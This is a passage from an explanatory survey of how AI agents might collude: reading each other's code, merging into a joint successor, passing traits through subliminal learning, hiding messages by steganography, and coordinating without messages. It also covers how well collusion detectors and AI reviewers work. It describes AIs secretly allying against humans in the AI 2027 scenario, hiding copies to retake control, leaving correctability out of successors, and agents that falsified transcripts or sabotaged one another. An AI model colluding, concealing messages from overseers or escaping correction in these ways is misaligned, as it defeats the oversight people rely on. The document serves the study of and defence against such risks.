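All these programs make their decisions in code that another program can analyse. An AI agent's harness is also readable, but the agent's decisions mostly come from a neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's weights as incomprehensible to other agents, because they are a very long list of numbers and different lists can produce the same behaviour.

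Suppose the shop's two agents, A and B, show each other their harnesses. B can see that A's harness sends each pull request to a model and follows the model's answer, but B can't work out from the harness what that answer will be. To use FairBot's method, B would need a proof about the output of a network with billions of weights.

Instances of one model can act differently because their instructions and histories differ, even though their shared weights seem to make them easier to compare. One may approve a change that another rejects. Even if their instructions and histories matched, the weights would contain no explicit rule to cooperate with copies.

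Simulation is the most realistic of the three methods. If B can run A's model, B can show it a faulty change and see whether it approves. B also needs some knowledge of A's instructions, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Duclaux and colleagues point out that such testing deters cheating only if the real situation looks the same as the tests. People who evaluate AI systems have the same problem.

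### Language models that submit programs

A language model can avoid part of this problem by writing a short program and letting that program decide. Before language models could do this well, reading an opponent's code was of little practical use. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the three best programs in an open 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

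Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they also replaced all other names with meaningless strings. Models have improved a lot since then, but predicting what FairBot's opponent will do is harder than this test, because the opponent's choice can depend on FairBot's own code.

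The researchers then had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. In each of ten stages, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one that could, while running, read the opponent's current program.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they did not do much better than those opponents. All three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to the others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the results to simulate a population in which successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where players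 collected coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their score took over.

This is good evidence that language models can write programs in response to other programs, but weak evidence that they can make agreements through code. Each program played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, so it could use tit for tat without reading its opponent's code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, as the agents settled on simple strategies that responded to earlier moves. A proper test of program equilibrium would have needed a single-round game.

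Lin and colleagues have a language model rewrite one player's program in response to another's, using feedback from the scores and software tests. They report success in several simple coordination games and a game where agents gather food together. Players in such games mostly gain by working together, so the results are weak evidence about whether code can prevent betrayal.

Glass's own experiment comes closer to a one-shot agreement, but uses ordinary language instead of code. Each player submits a short document describing how it would treat others. One player then reads the other's document and decides whether to share a sum equally or take all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 made every decision by applying the deciding player's document to the other player's.

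The documents that made sharing depend on the other's strategy did best. The purely selfish document received a share only from the document that always shared. However, cooperating required little sacrifice in this game, because Glass scored payoffs on a scale where each additional unit counts for less. With 60 units to divide, receiving a share raised a document's score about five times as much as giving one lowered it.

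Glass observes that a language model can recognise a cooperative strategy however its author words it, but may also misread one. An agent that relied on such a reading would be relying on a judgement rather than a proof like FairBot's, and an opponent could try to write a document that sounded more cooperative than it was. The players in this experiment also could not break their word, because Claude applied their documents for them, whereas an agent that only publishes a description of its strategy can still do something else.

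### Too many possible agreements

Tennenholtz proved that programs can support many outcomes besides equal cooperation. Any combination of average payoffs that the players can produce by choosing their actions, possibly at random, can be a program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that minimum is 1.

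Suppose both players submit the same program, which defects unless the two texts match. If they match, A cooperates and B tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate. A gets 3 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 1.5, and B gets 3 or 5, an average of 4. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1, so the lopsided agreement is just as stable as the fair one.

The theorem doesn't cover how the players come to submit the same program. If each player submits the version that favours itself, the texts differ and both get 1. The players therefore have to agree on a program before the code can enforce their agreement. FairBot doesn't solve this problem either. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the game into a bargaining problem and give no guidance on how to settle it. They expect bargaining to be even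 harder when three agents have to divide a prize.

Similar disagreements appeared in Glass's game. One document did not share with any player that was generous to exploiters, which included the player that always shared. Another did not share with any player that would take from the player that always shared. Both documents were meant to protect cooperation, but they took from each other.

Duclaux and colleagues studied which agreement a population might reach. They used eight programs, including Critch's form of FairBot, and payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. They found three groups of equilibria. Players always cooperated in the first, always defected in the second, and cooperated 11 times out of 18 in the third, where the average payoff was 1.5. When they simulated populations in which high-scoring programs became more common, every population ended in full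 cooperation.

This suggests that cooperation can win without negotiation, at least in a game where full cooperation is clearly the best outcome for both players. The result depends on which programs are available, though. With a larger collection of ten programs, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation. None of the collections seems to have included programs that demanded an unequal split, which would make bargaining difficult.

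### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

A player could show the other a cooperative program but run a different one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, reading code loses its advantage. The only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises between programs are then those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both defect. *Conditional Recall* (2025) raises the same concern about code that can be modified after inspection or cannot be fully inspected.

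Agents may still learn enough from partial information. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each of the eight programs could find out about its opponent, from nothing (0) to its exact identity (1), and how cautious the programs were. With a caution of 0.8, for example, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% likely to be facing an opponent it would cooperate with.

At that level of caution, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information was 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14, or 0.07 when the information came from similarities in the programs' text rather than their behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed complete information. The researchers tested only these small programs, but they expect more transparency to increase collusion among leading language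 models too. They warn that collusion would undermine safety methods in which AI systems check one another.

Tennenholtz's model avoids the problem because a shared computer runs the programs as the players submitted them. Without such a computer, agents would need another guarantee, such as building the program together while each of them watches. The July 2026 agents had no such guarantee, since their signatures could not show what an agent would do next.

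Agents on a shared platform may be closer to Tennenholtz's model. If an operator keeps every harness in a repository that all the agents can read, and always runs the stored version, it gives the agents good evidence about one another's harnesses without meaning to help them collude. But overseers can read the same files, so they are more likely to find an agreement written into a harness than one that depends on the models' weights.

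## Merging two AI systems or building a joint successor

In theory, two AI systems that cannot trust each other's code could together build a third system that pursues a compromise between their goals, then let it replace them both. No AI systems have done this. If it became possible, people could no longer count on rivalry between powerful systems to keep each of them in check.

### Dai's argument for merging

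In the mailing-list message *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when managers pursue their own interests instead of the owners'.

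Dai describes merging two AIs as creating a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. The original AIs then give the new AI all their information and physical assets. Dai expects merging to suit AIs better than companies because the new AI would have no interests apart from the agreed ones, so agency costs would not continue. The original AIs would only have to check, while building the new AI, that it would pursue the agreed function.

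Dai thought that verifying a jointly built system would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. An existing AI can show one program and run another, which is also the main weakness of program equilibrium. If the two AIs write the new system together, on a machine that both can inspect, neither has to rely on the other's claims about the new system's code.

The same reasoning applies to the AIs that remain after the first merger. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single AI with no rivals, to get the most out of cooperation. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves might adopt one combined utility function, if a trusted third party could verify the change. Dai pointed out that this process might stop with two groups, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

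The weakest step is probably the claim that agency costs disappear. A successor that ran a large economy would need many instances with different information and different jobs. Anthropic's translating agents ran on one model and still sabotaged one another when their instructions conflicted. A successor might avoid this if all its instances had the same stable goals, but its builders would also have to verify that they did.

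### Fighting, trading and merging compared

*Value handshakes*, a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example by the writer Scott Alexander in which one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into thumbtacks. If they fought, either could be wiped out, both would waste resources on weapons, and the winner might be too weak to resist a third party. War would also be pointless if both could predict the winner.

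A small example with invented numbers shows what each AI would gain from each option. Two AIs each own 50 iron mines and 50 copper mines. In a year, an iron mine can supply enough metal for 3 tonnes of paperclips or 1 tonne of thumbtacks, and a copper mine enough for 1 tonne of paperclips or 3 tonnes of thumbtacks. One AI cares only about how many tonnes of paperclips are made, and the other only about tonnes of thumbtacks.

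If the two AIs don't deal with each other, each makes 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200 tonnes. If they fight, they destroy a fifth of the mines, and the winner makes 80 × 3 + 80 × 1 = 320 tonnes. With equal forces, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 160 tonnes on average. If they swap mines, the paperclip AI gets all the iron and the thumbtack AI gets all the copper, and each makes 300 tonnes. Suppose each then uses a tenth of its output to guard its mines and check that the other keeps to the deal. A merged AI would use the mines in the same way, but suppose building and checking it takes a tenth of the first year's output.

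| Arrangement | Tonnes a year of each product |
|---|---|
| Fight, and the winner takes everything | 160 on average |
| Stay apart | 200 |
| Trade | 270 |
| Merge | 270 in the first year, then 300 |

Merging comes out ahead because the AIs lose output for only a year, which illustrates Dai's argument. The ranking depends on that assumption. If building a trustworthy successor took ten years of each AI's output, or 3,000 tonnes, the saving of 30 tonnes a year would take a century to make up the loss.

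The AIs gain because they want different things, and trade alone gives each of them 70 of the 100 extra tonnes a year that merging eventually would. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives a similar example with people. One group wants to preserve wild ecosystems, and another wants to end the suffering of wild animals. If each has an even chance of complete victory, which it values at 100, each can expect 50. A compromise in which the second group spares the species that the first cares about most might guarantee both 60.

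### When a weighted sum gives one side everything

A merged AI with weight *w* on paperclips would maximise

*w* × paperclips + (1 − *w*) × thumbtacks.

An iron mine adds 3*w* to this sum if it makes paperclips and 1 − *w* if it makes thumbtacks, so it makes paperclips whenever *w* is above 1/4. Copper mines make thumbtacks whenever *w* is below 3/4. Any weight between these limits therefore gives 300 tonnes of each product, so the two AIs have little need to argue over which one to use. At a weight of 0.8, however, all 200 mines make paperclips.

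The formula works badly if the mines are all alike. Suppose each can make 1 tonne of either product. If the weight on paperclips is above 1/2, the merged AI makes 200 tonnes of paperclips and no thumbtacks. If the weight is exactly 1/2, every division scores the same, so it might still make only one product. In Alexander's example, an AI with a 60% chance of winning a war merges with its rival into an AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two tonnages, the merged AI would make only paperclips instead of that mix.

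One fix is a lottery in which the AIs build a successor that makes only paperclips, with probability 0.6, or only thumbtacks, with probability 0.4. The expected output is 120 tonnes of paperclips and 80 of thumbtacks, which these AIs value as much as a guaranteed 60–40 division. The AIs face the same odds as in a war but destroy nothing. The draw has to take place where neither AI can interfere with it, since the loser will want to back out.

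The problem also disappears if each additional tonne matters less than the one before. If each AI's utility is the natural logarithm of its tonnage, the merged AI chooses the paperclip tonnage *x* that maximises

0.6 ln(*x*) + 0.4 ln(200 − *x*).

The maximum is where 0.6/*x* = 0.4/(200 − *x*), so *x* is 120 and the shares match the weights. If utility is the square root of tonnage instead, the same weights give about 138 tonnes of paperclips and 62 of thumbtacks. The AIs therefore have to consider the resulting division when they agree on weights.

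Diminishing returns also make compromise more attractive than a gamble, and Tomasik compares compromising to buying insurance. Some goals, however, have increasing returns. If an AI values resources *M* at *M*², half of them are worth *M*²/4, while an even chance of getting them all is worth *M*²/2. Tomasik concludes that such agents may prefer not to compromise, but a lottery would give them the gamble they want without the losses from fighting.

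### Choosing weights when beliefs differ

The economist John Harsanyi gave a mathematical justification for the weighted sum in the 1950s. Suppose the members of a group agree on how likely each outcome is, and each maximises expected utility. If the group also maximises expected utility and prefers whatever all its members prefer, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

*A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post, explains a closely related result that does not assume the group has a utility function. For two AIs, each policy the successor could follow can be plotted as a point, with its value to one AI on the horizontal axis and its value to the other on the vertical axis. Because the successor can choose between policies at random, the points fill a shape without dents. If a policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that neither AI can gain unless the other loses, its point lies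 on the outer edge. A straight line can touch the shape at that point without cutting into it, and its slope gives the weights.

With identical mines, the outer edge is a straight line. The line that touches it at the 60–40 division also touches it at every other division, so no weights can single out 60–40. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests curving the edge by adjusting the utility functions very slightly.

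Critch's main result concerns parties that disagree about facts. The paper is about people, companies or countries that build a machine together, but the mathematics would also apply to two AIs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, and each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a value of 27 (0.9 × 30), compared with 20 from an even split.

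No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can follow this policy. If the weights are nearly equal it always splits the cake, and if they are very unequal it always favours the same person. Critch proves that a Pareto optimal machine must instead maximise

*w*₁ × P₁(*o* | *a*) × E₁(U₁) + *w*₂ × P₂(*o* | *a*) × E₂(U₂).

Here P₁(*o* | *a*) is the probability Alice assigned in advance to the machine's observations so far, *o*, given its actions so far, *a*. E₁(U₁) is the utility Alice expects under her own beliefs, and the terms with subscript 2 are the same quantities for Bob. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake looks red, they become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. With these weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while an even split scores 10.

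The machine in effect settles a bet between them. In a footnote, Dai had proposed averaging the two AIs' beliefs as well as their utility functions. With equal weights, that rule would always split the cake and give each of them 20, so both would choose Critch's rule instead.

These shifts multiply. If Alice and Bob start with equal weight, and Alice considered each observation nine times as likely as Bob did, Alice's weight is 729 times Bob's after three observations. A successor that began as an even compromise could end up pursuing one parent's goals almost exclusively. Both parents would accept this in advance, since each expects to be right, but the loser would later wish it had kept some power to renegotiate.

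The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch calls this assumption critical, because a party that knew the other had seen something useful would normally change its mind or offer to pay for the information. Tomasik hopes that very rational agents will mostly come to agree about facts. If they do, the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula is enough.

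### The joint successor in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, and one of its two endings includes a joint successor. In this ending, an American company's AI, Agent-5, and a Chinese company's AI, DeepCent-2, have different goals, and neither has the goals people intended. In 2028 they secretly agree to support each other's interests against humans. Each encourages its own country's military build-up by warning of the other country's weapons.

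In the scenario "AI 2027", the United States and China make peace in 2029. At their AIs' suggestion, the two countries agree to replace both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, and the Americans replace their chips under international monitoring. But the AIs build Consensus-1 to pursue a compromise between their own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

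Kokotajlo et al. also describe how two sides that distrust each other could gradually replace their AI systems with the joint successor while monitoring each other. If one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the other side as well as the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran the successor. Either side could hide data centres that still ran its old AI, but once the successor ran most of the infrastructure, it would search for them.

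The AI 2027 scenario is not evidence that AIs will build a joint successor. AI 2027 says that designing such a successor is impossible today. It also says that 2027 was the single most likely year for such AI in the forecasts behind it at the time, though the median estimates were later. The story is still useful because it shows that AIs can collude through a merger that people know about. People in the scenario approve the successor and supervise the exchange of chips, but they cannot check the successor's goals.

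The same team later published another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* According to a reader's comment on LessWrong, its ruling AI, again called Consensus-1, limits one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, leaving the rest for people to distribute. Enforcing fixed shares avoids the problem with weighted sums but loses some of the efficiency that made merging attractive, because the AIs would have to trade again whenever they valued resources differently.

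### Objections to the merger argument

Dai's version needs utility functions that the AIs can write down and average, and a neural network may not contain such a function. Gatlen argues in *AI 2027 response* that a model's values are fused with the rest of its architecture, so nobody could easily extract them and put them into another system. Gatlen gives a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to move its own values with over 99% accuracy, but describes such figures as intuition.

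The best reply is that the AIs could write a treaty instead of averaging anything, and train the successor to follow it. *AI 2027* relies on this, reasoning that anyone who can make a superhuman AI follow a specification can make it follow a treaty. That seems right, but the AIs would first have to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Gatlen doubts that even a very capable AI would solve it within a month, as happens in the scenario, and expects such an AI to delay building a replacement it could not trust.

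Agreeing on weights is difficult partly because utilities have no common unit. If the paperclip AI reports its output in kilograms instead of tonnes, its numbers become a thousand times larger, and equal weights then give it every mine. The AIs could rescale both utilities, for example from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, but they would have to agree on the scale. Critch adds that each party has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal.

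Tomasik suggests that the likely result of a fight would settle the matter, so that stronger parties get more. This gives the AIs a starting point if they agree on the odds, but they may not. The range of deals that both would accept can also be wide. In the original example with iron and copper mines, each AI gets 200 tonnes if they stay apart. The paperclip AI could demand up to 333 tonnes, before costs, and still leave the thumbtack AI no worse off than without a deal. Trading AIs face the same dispute, so it is more a reason to doubt that AIs will cooperate smoothly than a reason to think they will trade instead of merging.

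Because software is easy to copy, an AI could also agree to the merger but hide a copy of itself, which could try to take back control once the other AI was gone. Gradual replacement makes this riskier for the AI that hides the copy but does not rule it out. Such replacement works best against an AI that needs large data centres to be dangerous, and less well if the AI could do a lot of damage from a few computers.

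Building a successor jointly is meant to deal with faked code, and it might work between equals. The case for it is weaker when one AI is much more capable. Gatlen asks how DeepCent-2 could tell whether Agent-5 was deceiving it about the successor's design, and compares DeepCent-2 to a used car buyer who can't judge the car's condition. The stronger AI could offer a proof that the successor would keep the agreement, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But nobody knows how to write such a proof about the goals of a large neural network, and the weaker AI would also have to trust the hardware.

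Gatlen proposes a simpler deal. Suppose that a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, with Agent-5 winning 40% of the time and DeepCent-2 winning 10%. They could instead agree to delete one of them at random, with an 80% chance that Agent-5 survives and a 20% chance that DeepCent-2 does. This doubles each AI's chance of survival without requiring them to combine their values. Gatlen admits that they would still need to make sure the loser was deleted.

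Together, these objections make a merger unlikely before AIs can reliably design the goals of other AIs, but they do not show that it would remain unlikely afterwards. Human control might be another obstacle. An AI that lets people correct it is a risky partner, because people could later change a successor that inherited this trait. But that risk also gives two AIs that want to merge a reason to leave the trait out of their successor.

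### What combining means for present systems

Developers today combine AI systems in several ways, none of which produces a negotiated compromise between the systems' goals. Merging agents' pull requests combines only the code the agents wrote. Developers can also combine two agents' harnesses, which gives a single agent both sets of tools but does not change the model that makes the decisions.

Two instances of one model already have the same weights, so the easiest way to merge them is to give a third instance both sets of instructions. In the coding experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, one agent given two conflicting requests satisfied them far more often than two agents that had one request each, worked at the same time and knew about each other. This is the closest present equivalent to Dai's merger, and it supports the idea that one system can avoid the coordination problems of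 two. However, the agents did not arrange the merger themselves, and they had no lasting goals to bargain over.

Developers can also average the weights of two models. This often works when both models were fine-tuned differently from the same base model, and the merged model may keep some of the skills of each. It usually fails for models trained separately from the start, because they may use different weights for the same job.

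Averaging the weights of two networks can produce one that doesn't work, even if the original two behave identically. This can happen in a network with just two internal units, each of which multiplies the input by a number and replaces any negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's result by another number and adds the two products. If the first and second pairs of numbers are both 1 and −1, the output always equals the input. Swapping the two units changes both pairs to −1 and 1 but doesn't change the output. If the original and swapped networks are averaged, every weight is zero, so the output is always zero. Even when averaging produces a working system, its goals won't necessarily be an average of the original systems' goals.

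The third method is to train one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. Developers do this to pass on skills, but it can also pass on traits they didn't intend. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in their 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which researchers instruct a teacher to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Although the lists contain no reference to cats, a student trained on them sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

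The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later work found that capabilities and backdoors can also pass between models this way. The transfer depends largely on a few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. When researchers left these positions out of training, most of the effect disappeared.

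*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to predict those numbers learns a similar shift, and with it the preference for cats. The explanation fits the finding that some traits, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, did not pass to the student, because adding the corresponding shift directly to a model did not produce those traits either.

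Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. If that is right, other kinds of training may carry less risk. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that only closely related models could influence each other. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that teacher and student need not share their starting weights, training data, size or architecture, though the influence can be stronger in one direction than the other.

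These results show that one model can change another's preferences through data that looks harmless to a person reading it. They do not show collusion, because the researchers chose the traits and the teachers were not trying to influence anyone. An AI that helped produce its successor's training data might be able to use this effect deliberately, but it would be an imprecise way to carry out an agreement. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that training on one teacher's numbers also increased the student's preference for related colours, sometimes more than for the teacher's own favourite.

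## Why collusion is hard for people to detect, and how well detectors work

Colluding agents could pass each other messages that look harmless to people, like the lists of numbers that gave a student model its teacher's fondness for cats. They could also act together without any messages. An overseer who reads the code may find nothing wrong with any single change, and an AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote it. Researchers have therefore built detectors that read agents' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. These detectors score very well in some tests, but later work suggests they mostly pick up whether somebody told the agents to collude. Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if collusion is rare.

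### Messages hidden in ordinary text

Steganography hides a message inside text or data that looks ordinary, so an overseer doesn't know that there is a message. Encryption hides only the content of a message, so an overseer can still see that two agents are exchanging something unreadable, and can forbid it.

A method of steganography is perfectly secure if texts that carry a hidden message have the same probability distribution as ordinary texts. That is, S(x) = C(x) for every text x, where C(x) is the probability that an agent with nothing to hide writes x, and S(x) is the probability that an agent hiding a message writes it.

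Suppose an overseer thinks, before reading a text, that it hides a message with probability *b*. After reading it, the overseer should think that the probability is

*b* × S(x) / (*b* × S(x) + (1 − *b*) × C(x)).

If S(x) and C(x) are equal, they cancel and leave *b*, so the overseer learns nothing about whether there is a message. A cleverer overseer would do no better, because the text contains no evidence either way.

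Undetectable hidden messages were once mostly a theoretical worry, because the sender has to match the probabilities of ordinary writing, and nobody knows those exactly for human writing. A language model assigns a definite probability to every text it might write, which gives the sender a known distribution to match. The sender and receiver still need to share a secret that the overseer doesn't have.

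*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) explains why agents might hide their collusion. Suppose two agents score 1 point each by working honestly and 2 each by colluding, but each loses 4 if the overseer sees them arranging it. Open collusion leaves each with −2, which is worse than honest work, but secret collusion leaves each with 2. A penalty for visible collusion therefore gives the agents a reason to conceal it. Training on such a score might be enough to produce concealment, even if the agents have no wish to deceive anyone.

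The researchers also tested six models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable. Without discussing it first, two copies of GPT-4 agreed on a simple way to encode messages in about 56% of trials, and on a complex one in about 16%. In tests with an overseer, a pair of GPT-4 agents got a hidden message through about 26% of the time. GPT-4 could not do the encryption needed for the more advanced methods unless it had a tool for running code. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and ordinary security would probably contain the models of that time.

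Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. Rose and colleagues cite a June 2026 study in which Rippin and colleagues showed that language models can do secure steganography if they have coding tools and some shared resources. They also cite Mathew and colleagues, who found in 2024 that simple hidden messages can emerge in training without instruction if the rewards happen to favour them. The first result is about ability and the second about inclination, but neither shows that today's agents hide messages in ordinary use.

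Rose and colleagues also built a test in which four AI players played blackjack. Before each of 20 games, two players privately agreed on a code. One then counted cards and used ordinary table talk to signal when the other should raise its bets. Claude Sonnet read the conversations and caught only 11 of the 20 colluding pairs, even with examples from the training data for the researchers' own detector. Carissa Cullen, one of the researchers, says in Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when they told it to look for suspicious behaviour.

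A text monitor could tell the games apart if it had seen a few examples of the same kind of code, so its main problem was not knowing what to look for. Overseers will often have the same problem, since colluding agents would have no reason to provide examples.

An overseer can also reword every message before delivering it. This destroys anything hidden in the choice of words, but an agent can still hide information in its choice of which point to make. If eight points would be suitable and all are equally likely, that choice can carry up to 3 bits per message (log₂ 8) even after perfect rewording, which is enough to signal a vote but slow for sending a program. Rewording also delays the agents and can spoil instructions that depend on exact wording, as instructions about code often do.

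Checking what the agents do is usually better than searching for their hidden messages. A hidden message causes harm only if somebody acts on it, and in the blackjack games the second player's bets rose and fell with the count, however well the pair hid their signals. Likewise, if the online shop's owner tests the code that agents A and B merge, the tests can find a double charge even if nobody knows how the agents agreed to approve it. This works only if the harm is visible in time to undo it.

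### Agents that choose alike

Agents may not need a communication channel if each can guess what the others will do. Game theorists use the term Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling, for an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Instances of the same model are good at finding such points, often without trying. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch the same name, although they could have typed almost anything. Two agents picked at random would have matched at least 35% of the time (18 × 17 of the 30 × 29 ordered pairs).

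Anthropic calls its agents "low variance". In a writing workshop with no set subject, multiple agents in multiple runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

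If agents coordinate this way, an overseer who reads every message will find no evidence of it. It is also easy to see collusion where there is none, because two agents that approve the same faulty change may have done so without considering each other.

In an experiment by Rose and colleagues, following a set-up by Shi and colleagues, two agents accepted or rejected each other's work over ten rounds. A fault in the character count stopped the agents from sending each other enough to check the work properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion, but the agents' explanations mentioned it in only 2 of those rounds. Rose and colleagues say the agents may have colluded deliberately or judged badly. The lack of mentions doesn't help decide which, because an agent that merely judged badly would have had no collusion to mention.

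Running the agents separately can help distinguish agreement from coincidence. Suppose two agents working in isolation both approve a certain kind of fault in 35% of trials. If they also do so in 35% of trials when they work together, there is no sign of an agreement, but 90% would be suspicious. The comparison fails if each isolated agent reasons that other instances will make the same choice and that it should therefore collude, because the isolated agents would then approve the fault just as often. Anthropic also expects agents outside its experiments to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and run on different models, so the owner would have to copy the real conditions closely.

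### Harmless changes that cause harm together

Suppose agent A changes a shop's software so that discount codes apply to every product, and agent B lets customers pay for anything with a gift card. Each change is reasonable and passes its tests. But a customer with a 20% discount code can now use a £100 gift card to buy a £125 gift card, then use that to buy a larger one. After ten purchases, the card is worth about £931. The agents could cause this by accident or on purpose, and the code would look the same.

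*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* cites a 2026 experiment in which Makins and colleagues divided an attack among several instances of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together. Reviewers of pull requests face a similar problem, because they normally judge one request at a time.

People can rarely check every combination of code changes. Anthropic's group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980 pull requests in 12 hours, or one every 44 seconds. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 163 hours to read them all once. The agents merged few of these requests, but the 980 form 479,710 possible pairs, and some faults arise only when three or more changes are combined. The transcripts from the July 2026 incident were also too long for investigators to read in full, and some contained entries that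 the agents involved had falsified.

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that human review of agents' code has become a formality, in which reviewers approve a change because it looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny would take too long. Developers at large companies already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. Monperrus also cites an older Microsoft study, which concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", at least not deep ones, and are more useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. In Monperrus's view, agents should review routine changes, and people should review only high-risk changes and those the agents flag.

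The argument about volume is convincing, but the proposal depends on the reviewing agents being honest. Monperrus offers no new measurements and doesn't discuss collusion. If human reviewers find few bugs, their approval is less reliable than people assume, but that is no reason to trust an agent's approval more. Colluding reviewers would also avoid flagging the changes that a person most needs to see.

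An owner can detect more by testing the assembled program. A test that checks whether any series of purchases leaves a customer with more credit than they paid for would catch the gift card fault, regardless of who caused it or how many changes it took. The owner could also have somebody review all recent changes that affect prices together. Both methods depend on people guessing where the harm might be. They work well for financial losses, which are easy to count, but less well for harms such as a gradual loss of privacy.

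### Reviewers that miss the same faults

Adding AI reviewers helps only if they miss different faults. Suppose the reviewers are instances of the same model and each misses 10% of faults. Half of those are faults that no instance can recognise, and the reviewers' other misses are independent. Two reviewers would then both miss 5.3% of faults, compared with 1% if all their misses were independent. Three would all miss 5.0%, and adding more reviewers would never bring the rate below 5%.

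Monperrus concedes that a model family may fail to notice the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* gives a little evidence of such shared blind spots. In its experiment, two models read the public discussions of agents running on Qwen3-14B and looked for collusion. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest groups, a judge also running on Qwen3-14B caught 10% of the attempts to collude, while a judge running on Mistral-Small-24B caught 25%. But Mistral is a larger model, and the two judges did equally well when scored across all thresholds, so the difference may have little to do with family.

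Two of Anthropic's experiments suggest that groups of AI reviewers can fail in other ways. In the first, four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only individual agents knew the decisive facts. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A reviewer that notices a fault may therefore fail to mention it, or fail to convince the others.

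In the second experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have worked out which source was lying, but nobody told it to try. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Colluding authors might exploit this trust by explaining away a fault. Mythos 5's better results suggest that this weakness shrinks as models improve, though some models did well in only one of the two experiments.

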